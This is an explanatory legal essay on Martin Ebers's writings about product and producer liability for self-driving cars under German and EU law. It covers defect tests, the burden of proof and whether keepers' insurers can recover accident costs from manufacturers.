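# Martin Ebers on Product and Producer Liability for Autonomous Vehicles

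## Ebers's writings on self-driving cars and the German law they examine

Under German law, a person injured by a self-driving car may have claims against its keeper, its driver, if it has one, and its manufacturer. The keeper (Halter) is the person who runs the vehicle at their own expense and controls its use, often but not always its owner. The manufacturer can face two different claims. Product liability (Produkthaftung) rests on the German Product Liability Act, which implements a 1985 EU directive and requires no proof of fault. Producer liability (Produzentenhaftung) is older. The courts developed it from the general tort rule in section 823 of the Civil Code, and it makes the manufacturer liable for breaching a duty. Since 2017, the legal scholar Martin Ebers has been writing about how these two claims work when software does the driving, and whether they will make manufacturers pay.

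Ebers is professor of IT law at the University of Tartu in Estonia and co-founder and president of the Robotics and AI Law Society (RAILS). The main publications listed in his 2023 *Curriculum Vitae* include a study of more than 1,100 pages on rights, remedies and sanctions in EU private law (2016) and *Algorithms and Law* (2020), co-edited with a colleague.

### The texts and the question behind them

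Ebers's chapter "Autonomes Fahren: Produkt- und Produzentenhaftung" ("Autonomous driving: product and producer liability") appeared in 2017, on pages 93 to 125 of Oppermann and Stender-Vorwachs's *Autonomes Fahren*. The handbook has fourteen authors, nearly all lawyers, and its topics on self-driving cars include criminal negligence, data protection and employment law.

Ebers's chapter is in the first edition of *Autonomes Fahren*. The second (2020) and third editions also contain a chapter called "Autonomes Fahren: Produkt- und Produzentenhaftung". Peter Kreutz wrote the one in the second edition and almost certainly the one in the third, since the list of contributors to Oppermann and Buck-Heeb's third edition includes him and not Ebers. The third edition came out on 20 November 2024, according to the publication record of its data protection chapter, *Datenschutzrechtliche Fragestellungen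 des autonomen Fahrens* (2024). Confusing the chapters would misrepresent Ebers's position, because he argued in 2017 for strict liability of manufacturers and Kreutz opposed it.

On 25 October 2021, Ebers returned to the subject in a lecture in Prague, *Producer's Liability for Damages caused by Autonomous Vehicles*. In the abstract, he writes that many scholars assume liability will shift towards the manufacturer, because users of autonomous vehicles cannot be held liable for what the vehicles do. He then sets out to test that assumption against German and EU product liability rules.

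Germans had been debating the subject for several years when Ebers joined in. Gless and Janal (2016) described the change as a move from the carriage without a horse to the carriage without a coachman, and asked whether traditional concepts of liability could survive it. Some German authors wanted to leave the law alone, others wanted to treat the manufacturer much like a keeper, and a few thought manufacturers already carried too much liability. Most of them agreed on which way liability was moving, and Ebers set out to test that assumption.

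A third text, "Autonomous Driving – Challenges under Estonian Law", has less to do with Germany. Ebers wrote it with Mats Volberg and Rauno Kinkar for a comparative law congress in Tübingen in autumn 2022, and it appeared in Kischel and Rodi's *Driving without a Driver* (2023). Reporters on several countries received the same questionnaire from the congress. Ebers and his co-authors answered for Estonia, and the criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf wrote the German report.

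The 2021 slides of the Prague lecture set out Ebers's argument about German law in detail. The evidence for his 2017 chapter on the same subject is a contemporary review and citations in later work. A step in the argument that appears on the slides may therefore go back to the chapter or may be new in 2021.

Tegel, a Heidelberg law student, published the review, *Buchrezension* (2018), in the online section of the university's student law journal. It covers the whole book in eight pages and describes Ebers's chapter in part of a sentence. According to Tegel, the chapter discusses how product and producer liability, the "Achilles' heel of autonomous driving", should be designed if injured people can be expected to claim against carmakers more often. Tegel puts the phrase in quotation marks, which suggests that it is Ebers's own.

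In 2017 Ebers expected more claims against manufacturers. This is consistent with the doubts he raised in 2021, since a manufacturer can face more claims and still pay few of them.

Later German authors also cite the chapter for two other points. On page 108 Ebers asked whether a manufacturer could escape liability altogether by arguing that an algorithm's capacity to change is a necessary property of the technology and therefore not a defect. Critics have replied that his worry applies only to cars that keep learning while they drive, which the critics do not expect to see soon, and that choosing an unpredictable technology does not excuse a manufacturer who failed to make it safe. On page 120 Ebers supported strict liability for manufacturers, meaning liability for the danger itself.

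### Four routes to compensation

Suppose a car in self-driving mode fails to recognise a cyclist and knocks her down. She has four possible claims, and they differ a good deal in what she has to prove.

The cyclist's easiest claim is against the keeper, under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act (Straßenverkehrsgesetz). The keeper is liable if the operation of the vehicle kills or injures a person or damages property. She does not have to show that anyone drove badly or that the car had a fault. The keeper can avoid liability by proving force majeure or, in some cases, by showing that somebody used the car without the keeper's knowledge or consent.

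Neither defence helps much when the software makes a mistake. Diestel, in *Die Haftung für Unfälle mit autonomen Fahrzeugen*, a Heidelberg dissertation on cars that never need a driver, argues that a control error cannot be force majeure, because force majeure has to come from outside. He would generally release the keeper from liability for a hacking attack that happens during the journey and that nobody could have prevented. An attacker who controls the car for a longer period is in the position of an unauthorised user. Diestel also argues that the keeper's liability would still have a basis if cars drove without error, because even a perfect car can be part of an accident, such as one caused by a small child, and section 7 covers that danger too.

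The driver's liability under section 18 of the same Act depends on fault, but the law presumes fault, so the driver has to disprove it. This presumption makes more sense for a driver who is steering than for one whom the law allows to look away. According to Tegel, two other contributors to the 2017 handbook, Christian Wolf and Nassim Eslami, argued that the presumption needed rethinking for autonomous cars. If a car has no driver, nobody can be liable under section 18.

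The passenger still has some duties. Diestel thinks whoever orders the journey must check the car for obvious faults before it sets off and must not interfere with the controls on the way. But these duties are based on section 823 of the Civil Code, so the cyclist would have to prove the breach.

Producer liability also rests on section 823. The cyclist claims that the manufacturer breached a duty of its own in designing or building the car, instructing its users, or monitoring how it performs after sale. Product liability, under section 1 of the Product Liability Act, depends on the defect itself, meaning that the product doesn't offer the safety people are entitled to expect. The Act imposes no duty to monitor products after sale.

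The two claims can also have different outcomes when a carmaker buys its driving software from another company. The carmaker is liable under the Product Liability Act for a defect that began with the supplier, but it is not automatically liable in tort for the supplier's breach of duty. Diestel expects the practical difference to be small, because the carmaker has its own final responsibility for the whole vehicle.

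Claims against manufacturers have so far played a minor part in practice compared with claims against keepers and drivers. This is unsurprising with ordinary cars, because technical failure caused only about 1 per cent of accidents in 2021, according to German statistics, and a victim who can rely on section 7 has little reason to look for a defect. Once software does the driving, a much larger share of the remaining accidents should be connected to the product, so the prediction that liability will shift to manufacturers is at least partly reasonable.

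But the usual reason for the prediction, that the users cannot be liable, is only partly right in German law. The driver may no longer be liable, but the keeper still is, whether or not the car was defective. The cyclist therefore doesn't have to sue the manufacturer, and any shift has to come mainly through recourse, when the keeper's insurer has paid her and tries to recover the money from the manufacturer.

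### What the legislature changed in 2017 and 2021

Both of Ebers's texts on German law date from years in which the legislature amended the Road Traffic Act. An amendment of 16 June 2017, which took effect five days later, allowed what the statute calls highly and fully automated driving functions. These correspond mainly to Level 3 on the international scale of driving automation, where the car drives but a human must take over when asked.

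Section 1b lets drivers turn their attention away from the traffic and the controls while the system is working, provided they stay alert enough to take over. They must do so without delay when the system prompts them, or when they should recognise from obvious circumstances that the conditions for using it no longer hold. Under Section 1a, a person who switches on the system and uses it to control the car is still its driver. Section 18 and its presumption of fault therefore still apply at Level 3, but a driver who looked away as the law permits and reacted properly when required now has a good defence.

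For accidents in which the driver did nothing wrong, the legislature doubled the limits on the keeper's strict liability where such functions are in use. The new limits were €10 million for personal injury and €2 million for property damage, according to the law firm CMS's guide *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*. The legislature did not change the manufacturer's liability.

The reform of summer 2021 went further and covered Level 4, where the car needs no driver within a defined area. Hilgendorf writes in his report in *Driving without a Driver* that Germany was the first country to legislate for autonomous vehicles. Section 1d requires such a vehicle to be able to drive itself within a specified operating area. The keeper proposes the area, such as a shuttle route between a station and a shopping centre, and the competent state authority has to approve it. The act sets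 no upper weight limit, so it covers heavy lorries as well as minibuses. Hilgendorf would have preferred to start with lighter vehicles or to set stricter requirements for heavy ones.

Under the act, the driver is replaced by a technical supervisor, a person who can approve particular driving manoeuvres or deactivate the car during operation. If a broken-down van blocks the lane and the car could pass only by crossing a solid line, the car waits for the supervisor to decide whether it may cross. The car's keeper is responsible for providing this supervision.

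Hilgendorf finds it remarkable that the legislature insisted on a natural person, since the work of a traffic control centre looks like an obvious task for a machine. But he offers some reasons for the requirement: nobody had yet shown that an AI system could do the work almost without error, a machine cannot owe damages, and the public would probably not accept cars supervised only by AI.

The supervisor does not count as a driver. CMS concludes that driver liability does not apply and that the supervisor can be liable only under general tort law. Fault is therefore not presumed, and the cyclist would have to prove that the supervisor was careless.

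The 2021 act imposed several duties on manufacturers in section 1f. Throughout the vehicle's development and operation, they must prove to the authorities that its electronic architecture and any systems connected to it are secure against attack. They must carry out a risk assessment and show that the vehicle's critical parts are protected against the dangers it identifies. The vehicle must have a sufficiently secure radio link, a system description and an operating manual, and the manufacturer must make a binding declaration that the vehicle meets the statutory technical requirements. Training for the people who will operate the vehicle is also compulsory. A manufacturer that discovers tampering must report it at once and take countermeasures.

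These are regulatory duties, and the act attached no new compensation rule to them. However, CMS notes that a manufacturer who neglects the cybersecurity duties may be liable for the resulting damage. The act also requires the keeper to store certain operating data, such as records of the supervisor's interventions and of unplanned lane changes, so that someone can reconstruct who or what caused an accident. Otherwise, liability still depends on the general rules on traffic accidents and defective products. A new EU product liability directive will replace the 1985 one for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

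Germany has had few Level 4 cars to which courts could apply these rules. In spring 2026, the CMS guide still described pilot projects, including the KIRA public transport shuttles around Darmstadt and the ride-pooling trial in Hamburg by Volkswagen's subsidiary Moia.

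## When a self-driving car counts as defective

Anyone claiming against the manufacturer, whether the cyclist or the keeper's insurer, has to show that something was wrong with the car. Ebers thinks the two routes for such a claim, producer liability and product liability, are much closer than lawyers usually suggest when they describe them as opposites and say that only producer liability depends on fault. His 2021 slides label both "fault-based".

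### How a defect translates into a breach of duty

Ebers is more cautious in *Follow-on-Klagen im Recht der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2025), a chapter on damages claims that rely on an authority's earlier finding that the defendant broke the law. He describes product liability as strict, reasoning that whoever creates the unusual dangers of modern production should bear the resulting harm. But in footnote 54 he adds that for design and instruction defects it is largely parallel to tort liability. A producer is liable only if the product is defective, and most of what lawyers mean by a defect can be restated as a duty of conduct. For the detailed argument about autonomous vehicles he cites pages 100 and following of his 2017 chapter, so he already held this view in 2017.

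People are entitled to expect brakes that work in the rain, but not a car that can never hurt anyone. To decide what they can legitimately expect, a court has to consider what the manufacturer could reasonably have built with the technology of the time. It considers the same thing in a tort case when it decides whether the manufacturer was negligent, which section 276 of the Civil Code defines as failing to take the necessary care. On this reasoning, a manufacturer who took that care has not designed a defective car.

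Gerhard Wagner, a private law scholar at Humboldt University in Berlin, comes to the same conclusion in his article *Produkthaftung für autonome Systeme* (2019, first published in December 2017). He cites the Federal Court of Justice's airbag decision, which applied the same standard for design and instruction defects under both regimes. He argues that a separate fault requirement adds nothing if the definition of a defect already includes the duty of care.

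Ebers's two descriptions therefore differ mostly in what they mean by "fault". The Product Liability Act does not require personal blame, but in claims about design or instructions it does in effect require that the producer fell short of an objective standard of care. "Fault-based" is a fair label in that second sense, though a little too broad, because the Act does not require such a failure for manufacturing defects. This also helps explain why Ebers supported strict liability in 2017, since he would have had less reason to ask for it if the existing Act were strict in substance as well as in name.

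### Manufacturing defects

A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from the manufacturer's own design. Suppose a self-driving car's sensors are well designed, but one leaves the factory with a hairline crack, so the car fails to detect a cyclist. If the manufacturer took every possible precaution and the cracked sensor still got through, German lawyers call it a runaway (Ausreißer).

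Under the Product Liability Act, the manufacturer is liable for runaways. In tort, it can in principle defend itself by showing that it breached no duty, but this is hard to prove. Since a case about a contaminated fowl pest vaccine, the courts have required the victim to prove only the defect and left the manufacturer to explain what happened inside its own business. The carmaker would have to show who made and inspected the sensor, what they did, and that no reasonable inspection would have found the crack. Evidence that its procedures were generally good would not be enough, because somebody might have skipped a step that day.

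Wagner concludes that the regimes differ very little, if at all, even for manufacturing defects. He points out that the Act doesn't guarantee complete freedom from such defects either, and cites a ruling on a cherry pastry. The comparison is not entirely convincing for cars, because it is harder to see why a cyclist should have to accept the risk of a defective sensor than why a customer should have to accept the risk of an occasional cherry stone.

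Software rarely has manufacturing defects. One could arise if the program did not copy completely from the manufacturer's server to the car and nobody noticed, or if the car already contained malware when it was sold. An error in the program itself is a design defect, because every car that runs the program has the same error. Vulnerability to hacking after the sale is also a design issue.

### Design defects and the search for a yardstick

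For ordinary products, the Federal Court of Justice compares the design with a safer alternative. The design is defective if the alternative would have prevented more harm than it would have cost. Roughly, with p for the probability of an accident, L for the resulting loss and c for the extra cost per car, the design is defective if

(p of the actual design − p of the alternative) × L > c.

In an invented example, a second camera costs €200 per car and cuts the chance of a €1 million injury over the car's lifetime from 5 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The camera prevents an average of €300 in harm per car, so a car sold without it is defective. Courts do not calculate so exactly. They also give life and health more weight than property, and they consider how a design change would affect sales.

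The alternative is clear for a camera but often unclear for software that has learned to drive. Ebers goes through several other yardsticks on his slides.

The manufacturer of a learning system cannot fully control or predict what the system will do, and Wagner cites the German scholar Zech for the view that autonomous robots are defective per se. That view fits poorly with the idea that calling a product defective amounts to saying the manufacturer breached a duty, because it would make the car defective whatever the manufacturer had done. In 2017 Ebers worried about the opposite argument, that unpredictability is a necessary property of the technology and therefore never a defect. Wagner rejects both arguments. He thinks a lack of control is a reason to demand more care, and that the manufacturer may sell the car only after taking every possible and reasonable measure to prevent harm.

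A malfunction does not by itself prove a defect, even when a car drives into a cyclist and has obviously not done what it was meant to do. If every such crash proved a defect, manufacturers would owe absolute safety, and the Federal Court of Justice has repeatedly called a general ban on endangering others "utopian". A malfunction can still reveal a design defect. If the software freezes at speed, for example, the manufacturer should probably have provided a safe mode in which the car leaves the traffic and stops.

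The fatal Tesla crash of May 2016 is a harder case. As Tegel recounts, the Autopilot apparently mistook the white side of a lorry for the bright sky or a road sign, and the car hit it without braking. Whether that was a defect depends on whether the manufacturer could have recognised the weakness beforehand and fixed it at reasonable cost. It also matters that the Autopilot, unlike a Level 4 system, required the driver to be able to take control at any moment.

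Technical standards would give courts a firmer basis for deciding whether a car is defective if they were specific enough. ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, mainly governs how manufacturers develop and produce those systems. It requires manufacturers to avoid unreasonable risk, which it defines as risk judged "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal concepts". This definition gives a judge little help in deciding what safety the public may expect, because it also depends on what society accepts.

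Even a precise standard would not settle whether a car is defective, because German courts treat standards and the safety requirements of public law as a minimum. A manufacturer that falls below them without taking an equally good precaution has breached its duty. But compliance is no defence if a conscientious manufacturer could see that accidents would still happen and had the technology to prevent them.

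### Comparing the car with a human driver

The remaining tests compare the car with another driver. In 2016, Georg Borges and Christian Gomille proposed comparing it with a careful human driver. Under their test, the car is defective if it breaks a traffic rule or fails to notice an obstacle when such a driver would not have. Courts can easily apply this test because judges have been assessing human driving for a century.

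Wagner objects that judging each crash separately examines the wrong act. Wagner thinks the duty of care should apply to the programming of the whole fleet, whose software learns from the experience of every car, because the manufacturer never decided how to treat a particular cyclist at a particular junction. The fleet may have far fewer accidents than human drivers, but it will have different ones, some of which will look absurd to a careful human. If each crash were judged separately, the manufacturer would be liable for these and would get no credit for the many accidents its software prevented.

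Wagner compares the system with human drivers to decide whether it should be on the road at all. It must be at least as safe as they are overall. The American tort scholar Mark Geistfeld argues that it should be twice as safe, and Wagner thinks German law should not demand more than that. Suppose human drivers would cause ten accidents per period and the software would cause five. Better software could prevent at most five more, but each period spent waiting for it would bring five accidents that the existing software would have prevented.

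This comparison covers only one period. Better software would keep preventing accidents for years, while the harm from waiting ends when the car goes on sale. The argument is therefore strongest if the manufacturer can also improve cars it has already sold, which makes its duties after sale more important than they are for ordinary products.

The fleet perspective also affects how manufacturers should program cars for accidents in which someone is bound to be hurt. Hilgendorf, who wrote the German report mentioned earlier, would allow them to favour a car's own passengers. Wagner disagrees, because the manufacturer is distributing risks among everyone on the road, and he thinks it must keep the number of victims as low as possible. He also warns that passenger protection could become an arms race between carmakers.

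### Comparing the car with the best system

Once self-driving cars are clearly safer than people, comparing them with human drivers no longer distinguishes good systems from mediocre ones. Ebers therefore also considers comparing them with the best available system. In the absolute version of this test, a car is defective if it is less safe than the best one, while the relative version allows it to be up to x per cent less safe.

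The choice between these tests can decide a case. Suppose human drivers cause 4 injury crashes per million kilometres, the car in question causes 2, and its safest rival causes 1.

| Test | Highest permitted rate | Result for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 4 | Passes |
| Best system, absolute | 1 | Fails |
| Best system, 50 per cent tolerance | 1.5 | Fails |
| Best system, 100 per cent tolerance | 2 | Passes |

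The same car is defective under two of the tests and not under the other two, although it crashes half as often as human drivers and would therefore meet Geistfeld's standard. A court cannot tell from the phrase "the safety people are entitled to expect" whether x should be 50 or 100. The Act does limit the comparison to rivals that were available when the manufacturer put this car on the market, since a product is not defective merely because a better one came out later.

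Wagner rejects the absolute version because it would make every car on the market defective except the best one. Every manufacturer would have to pay for all its cars' accidents, except the leader, which would pay for none. Since the software improves with use, newcomers might never catch up with the first company to enter the market, and liability costs would make this worse. He thinks a lower standard, such as the average system, would reduce the problem but not solve it. If a court allowed 4 accidents per million kilometres, a manufacturer with 5 would have to pay for all 5, although only one exceeded the limit.

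A tolerance of x per cent is open to the same objection, because a manufacturer just beyond the new line still pays for everything. Tolerance does help newcomers, and a large x may be enough to let them compete. But it also protects manufacturers who could easily have done better, so choosing x means deciding how much safety to give up for competition.

Wagner considers making the manufacturer pay only for the excess accidents. Nobody can tell which of the five accidents a better system would have avoided, so each victim would receive a fifth of the loss. In the invented example, the manufacturer would pay half of each claim under the absolute test, because one crash in two is excessive, and a quarter with a 50 per cent tolerance. Wagner finds this intolerable as a way of compensating victims but worth discussing for recourse between insurers, where the keeper's side has already paid the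 victim. This is perhaps the most useful idea in the discussion, because much of the manufacturer's liability in Germany is likely to take the form of recourse, but it would need reliable crash statistics for each fleet.

If the software has an identifiable blind spot, such as poor vision against low sun, a court can take the easier route of comparing that element with the same element in other systems, without comparing whole fleets. The car is defective if the manufacturer could have recognised the weakness and repaired it at a proportionate cost, without making the car less safe in other respects.

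Wagner doubts that such faults will always exist. Learning software has no separate rule for the accident situation, so changing how it behaves there may change how it behaves everywhere. He expects design liability to have little effect in those cases.

The French scholar Jean-Sébastien Borghetti went further in 2019. Ebers's 2025 chapter quotes him as writing that "defectiveness is not an adequate basis for liability", because showing that an algorithm is defective will usually be too hard or cost too much. This problem of proof would remain even if lawyers agreed on a yardstick and a value for x. It is weaker for a cracked sensor or a specific blind spot, and strongest where the only available complaint is that the whole system should have driven better. Wagner also finds little left of design liability in those cases, but for different reasons.

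### What the user must be told

An instruction defect exists when the product comes without the information people need to use it safely. A fully autonomous car needs little explanation of how to drive it, since the user only has to say where to go. According to Wagner, the manufacturer still has to tell the user several things:

- how to use the car properly, and for which purposes;
- not to interfere with the controls in ways the manufacturer did not intend, if interference is possible at all;
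- which additional software might disturb the driving system;
- which risks remain even when everything works as planned.

Level 3 systems require more explanation, because drivers need to know what the takeover prompt looks like and under which conditions they may use the system.

For the remaining risks, Wagner follows Geistfeld in arguing that the manufacturer should tell buyers what insurance for the car will cost, rather than describe possible accidents. Buyers could then compare the full costs of different cars, and a manufacturer that had spent money on safety would not lose customers just because its price was higher. Wagner admits that this goes beyond the existing duty to instruct, but he justifies it as a way to make up for how little liability for design defects would achieve. A liability premium is also an imperfect measure of a car's risks, because it covers harm to other people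 but not to the car's own occupants.

Warnings cannot replace a safe design. If a passenger's phone can connect to the car, the manufacturer has to protect the driving software against foreseeable misuse, and forbidding certain apps in the manual is not enough. Information for the buyer is also of limited use to a cyclist, who never saw the manual and did not choose the car.

### Where the two regimes part

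Up to this point, claims in tort and claims under the 1985 Directive (85/374/EEC) largely lead to the same result. Under both, courts judge the design by what was possible and recognisable when the manufacturer put the car on the market. But in tort the manufacturer has further duties after that date, and the Directive contains nothing similar.

The Federal Court of Justice developed these duties in cases about fungicides against apple scab. A manufacturer has to watch for previously unrecognised dangers in its products. Wagner justifies this on grounds of cost, because the manufacturer needs the information for its future production anyway and can therefore warn existing users cheaply. Traditionally, it had to collect and examine customers' complaints. A manufacturer whose cars send data back over the internet can find out much more, and Wagner concludes that its duty to evaluate the data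 grows accordingly.

The duty extends to some products made by others. In one case, a Honda motorcycle lost its grip on the road because of a handlebar fairing from another company. The court held the manufacturer responsible for monitoring certain accessories, including those it had recommended or made it possible to attach. For a self-driving car, the equivalent could be an app or the electronic road equipment on which the car relies. Wagner would hold a manufacturer liable if it controls access to its system and approves an app that then interferes with the driving. In an open system, the user who installs the app bears more of the responsibility, but the manufacturer must warn users and supply a security update once it learns of the problem.

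Tort law usually requires only a warning for products already sold. In a case about nursing-care beds, the Federal Court of Justice refused to make the manufacturer recall and repair the beds at its own expense where a warning could deal with the danger effectively. A manufacturer may have to do more if users are likely to miss or ignore the warning and endanger other people.

Wagner thinks this should change for software. Recalling and rebuilding a physical product is expensive, but a manufacturer that has to correct the program for new cars anyway can send the same correction to old ones for almost nothing. He therefore supports a duty to update, though Gerald Spindler and others disagree. Under Wagner's proposal, a warning would be enough once the manufacturer had stopped developing the product line, and a user who refused a free update would take over the risk.

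That last limit is questionable where the person at risk is a cyclist, because the court in the nursing-bed case left room for stronger measures when users ignore a danger and thereby threaten others. A manufacturer that can switch off the self-driving function remotely might have to do so.

Under the 1985 Directive, a manufacturer is liable only for defects that existed when it put the product on the market. Ebers criticised this rule in 2025 because some products keep learning after they reach the market and many remain under the manufacturer's control. The Directive also excuses a manufacturer if the state of science and technology at the time made the defect impossible to discover. Wagner doesn't expect this defence to help carmakers much, since software-driven cars are known to make dangerous mistakes, even if nobody can predict each one.

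If a car was safe when it left the factory and an update made it dangerous two years later, an injured cyclist has no claim under the old Directive. She must rely on tort law and prove that the manufacturer neglected its duties after the sale. The 2024 Directive, which replaces the old one, covers defects from later updates within the manufacturer's control, but only in newer products.

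## Why Ebers expected manufacturers to escape paying

Whichever test of defectiveness a court applies, the person claiming against the manufacturer has to prove that the car failed it. In his 2021 lecture, Ebers argued that this burden of proof would often protect manufacturers from paying, so liability would not shift to them in the way many scholars assumed. He expected the keeper's insurer to compensate victims and then fail to recover the money from the manufacturer.

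### From the cyclist to the keeper's insurer

Under Article 4 of the 1985 Directive, an injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Damage is usually easy to prove; an injured cyclist, for example, has medical bills and a broken bicycle. Ebers gave three reasons why the defect and the causal link are difficult to prove.

The first reason is that many firms contribute to one vehicle. Different companies may supply the cameras, the driving software and the maps, and the cyclist cannot easily find out which one made the mistake. She can avoid part of this problem by suing the carmaker, which is also liable under the Product Liability Act for its suppliers' defects. But she still has to show that the cause lay in the product and not, for example, in the keeper's failure to install an update.

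Crash data may also be missing. Without a record of what the sensors detected, an expert may be unable to say whether the car failed to detect a cyclist or detected her but braked too late. Because the AI is opaque, even a complete record may not explain why the software mistook her for something else. The expert could then show that the car made a mistake, which is not enough to prove a defect.

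The cyclist can avoid all of this by claiming from the keeper, who is strictly liable and must have liability insurance. German law lets her claim directly from the insurer and generally gives it three months to process the claim, according to *Reasonable, Adequate and Efficient Allocation of Liability Costs for Automated Vehicles* (Pütz, Murphy and colleagues, 2018). She has little reason to sue a carmaker as well unless her loss exceeds the limits on the keeper's liability.

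Damage from a very large accident can exceed the keeper's liability limits. Pütz and colleagues describe the most expensive German motor liability claim on record, in which a car hit a train, which derailed and struck another train. Ten people died, about 80 were injured, and the insured loss was about €30 million. If driving software had caused the accident, the victims would have had to claim anything above those limits from the manufacturer.

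After paying the cyclist, the insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Insurance law aspects of autonomously driven vehicles*, the cyclist's claim against the manufacturer should pass first to the keeper under section 426 of the Civil Code, which deals with people who are jointly liable, and then to the insurer under section 86 of the Insurance Contract Act. The firm notes that no statute expressly makes the manufacturer jointly liable with the keeper.

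The insurer acquires only the cyclist's claim, so it has to prove the same defect and causal link. If it cannot, or decides not to try, the insurer bears the loss and eventually passes it on to the keepers who pay its premiums.

Ebers objected to this result because the manufacturer is usually what economists call the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. Making that party pay for accidents gives it a reason to prevent any that would cost more than their prevention. A manufacturer can correct a mistake in every car that runs the same software, while a keeper can do little more than maintain the car and install updates.

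### When recourse is worth the cost

Suppose the cyclist loses €60,000 and the keeper's insurer pays her in full. To recover the money, the insurer would have to spend €15,000 on expert evidence, and it has a 20 per cent chance of success. Its expected gain from suing is

0.20 × €60,000 − €15,000 = €12,000 − €15,000 = −€3,000.

The insurer therefore does not sue. The figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out court fees and the rule that the loser pays the winner's costs. With the same expert's bill, suing would be worthwhile only if the insurer had a more than 25 per cent chance of winning. For a loss of €20,000 it would need a chance of more than 75 per cent, so recourse is especially unlikely after ordinary accidents with moderate injuries.

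Recourse may be a little more attractive in practice than the example suggests, because an insurer has many customers whose cars may run the same software. If the same expert report supported two claims like the cyclist's, the insurer would expect to recover €24,000 for the €15,000 it spent. Reusing a report helps most when a weakness causes similar accidents repeatedly, and does not help much with a single strange mistake that no expert can trace.

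Pütz and colleagues reached much the same conclusion three years before Ebers's lecture and examined insurers more closely. Because technical failures cause so few accidents with ordinary cars, motor insurers have needed little engineering knowledge and have rarely pursued manufacturers. To bring a claim about driving software, insurers would need technical experts and data from the vehicle. Without both, an insurer may not even be able to estimate its chance of success.

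They also doubt that insurers would want to win recourse claims against manufacturers. If recourse regularly shifted accident costs to manufacturers, some premium income would move from motor insurance to product liability insurance. The keeper may lose a no-claims discount because of the accident but cannot make the insurer sue, since neither the law nor the standard policy requires it. They therefore propose requiring insurers to pursue recourse in their customers' interest.

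This argument about motives is weaker than the one about expertise. An insurer that recovers €60,000 keeps the whole benefit but shares the effects of any decline in motor premiums with its competitors. To protect the market, insurers would all have to refrain from suing, and each would be tempted to sue anyway. Pütz and colleagues studied the law and the incentives, not insurers' claims records, so they cannot say how often insurers would give up.

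Some claims would fail even with perfect evidence. The Product Liability Act does not cover damage to property in commercial or public use, so an insurer that has paid for a bus or a set of traffic lights cannot recover the money under it. The Act also excludes property losses of up to €500, though these made up only 0.43 per cent of motor liability losses in 2015. Its limit of €85 million for injuries from the same defect could be more serious if one software error caused accidents across a fleet. Claims under the Act expire ten years after the car reaches the market. An insurer can avoid several of these restrictions by suing in tort, but its claim then also depends on the manufacturer's duties.

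The insurance lawyer Christian Armbrüster thinks the question matters little in practice, because car owners pay either way, through their premiums or through the price of the car. Pütz and colleagues reply that it matters how they pay. If manufacturers bear the cost of accidents, unreliable cars become more expensive and harder to sell, which gives manufacturers a reason to test them more carefully. Manufacturers would also bear the risk that accidents cost more than expected, whereas an insurer can raise its premiums the following year.

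Premiums could have some of the same effect if insurers charged more for models with bad safety records. Buyers would then have a reason to avoid those models even if no insurer sued the manufacturer. This incentive would be slower and less direct than having to pay for each accident, but the manufacturer would not escape all the consequences of an unsafe design.

### What recorded data can prove

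When Ebers gave the lecture in October 2021, the new German act on Level 4 vehicles already required keepers to store operating data. *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving*, a guide to the reform by the law firm Luther, describes the act's rules on storing and using this data as extensive. The rules weaken his point about missing data, at least for these vehicles, because a stored record can show whether a person or the software made the decisive choice and can help rule out other causes of the accident.

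Such a record is less useful for proving a design defect. It may show that the car moved into the cyclist's path, but not why the software steered it there or whether a better design was available at a reasonable cost. An expert may need to know how the manufacturer trained and tested the system and how the rest of the fleet performs to establish this, and the manufacturer has most of that information.

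Even so, modestly better evidence could change an insurer's decision. If the records in the earlier example cut the expert's bill to €10,000 and raised the chance of success to 30 per cent, the expected gain would be €18,000 − €10,000 = €8,000, and the insurer would sue. Missing data is therefore the easiest of the obstacles Ebers describes for legislation to remedy. The software's opacity is harder to address, and several lawyers have proposed shifting the burden of proof instead.

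### Proposals to move the burden of proof

Christian Wolf and Nassim Eslami made one such proposal in the same 2017 handbook as Ebers's chapter. They argued that keepers, drivers and insurers should no longer have to prove a defect in a self-driving car, because the error originates within the manufacturer's sphere and the manufacturer has better access to the relevant data. In Tegel's summary, the manufacturer would first have to explain why the car it put on the market was not defective. If the claimant cast doubt on that explanation, the manufacturer would have to prove it.

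The insurer would still need some expertise to challenge the explanation. But if that expertise cost €5,000 instead of €15,000, suing in the cyclist's case would be worthwhile even with a 20 per cent chance of success.

Pütz and colleagues would presume a defect whenever a car causes a crash in automated mode, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. They expect manufacturers to offer evidence about the keeper or driver, such as poor maintenance or improper use. They think few accidents would have such causes, so most cases would never reach a court. If manufacturers could rebut the presumption only in this way, they would have to pay for accidents that no reasonable design could have prevented, and their liability would be close to strict liability for the danger itself. Wolf and Eslami's plan would still let a manufacturer win by showing that its car was sound.

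On 1 April 2021 the Federal Council, which represents the German states, also suggested presuming both defect and causation in some cases, for example when a self-driving car crashes with no other road user involved. Taylor Wessing reports that the Council had in mind insurers seeking recourse as well as injured keepers. But the Council wanted the government to raise the matter in the EU negotiations on product liability. The Bundestag took note of the suggestion, and Taylor Wessing did not expect it to become part of the 2021 act.

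Luik and Kinkar (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Non-Contractual Liability*, instead accept that the motor insurer pays. They want motor insurance throughout the EU to cover the new risks of autonomous vehicles, with recourse only against the person ultimately liable. They reject compulsory insurance for manufacturers because it would create a second system alongside motor insurance. Their plan would protect victims well, but insurers would still have to prove their claims against manufacturers.

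### How much Germany could change alone

Ebers held that Germany could not solve the problem alone, because the 1985 Directive fully harmonises its field and forbids member states to set stricter or laxer rules. He relied on the Court of Justice's decision of 25 April 2002 in *González Sánchez* (C-183/00). The claimant had contracted hepatitis C from a blood transfusion, and older Spanish law was more favourable to her than the Directive, as Agence Europe's *Advocate General Geelhoed rejects compensation of a Spanish woman* (2001) reported. The Court held that implementing the Directive could restrict rights under a general national system "having the same basis" (quoted in Mondaq's *Liability of Manufacturers*).

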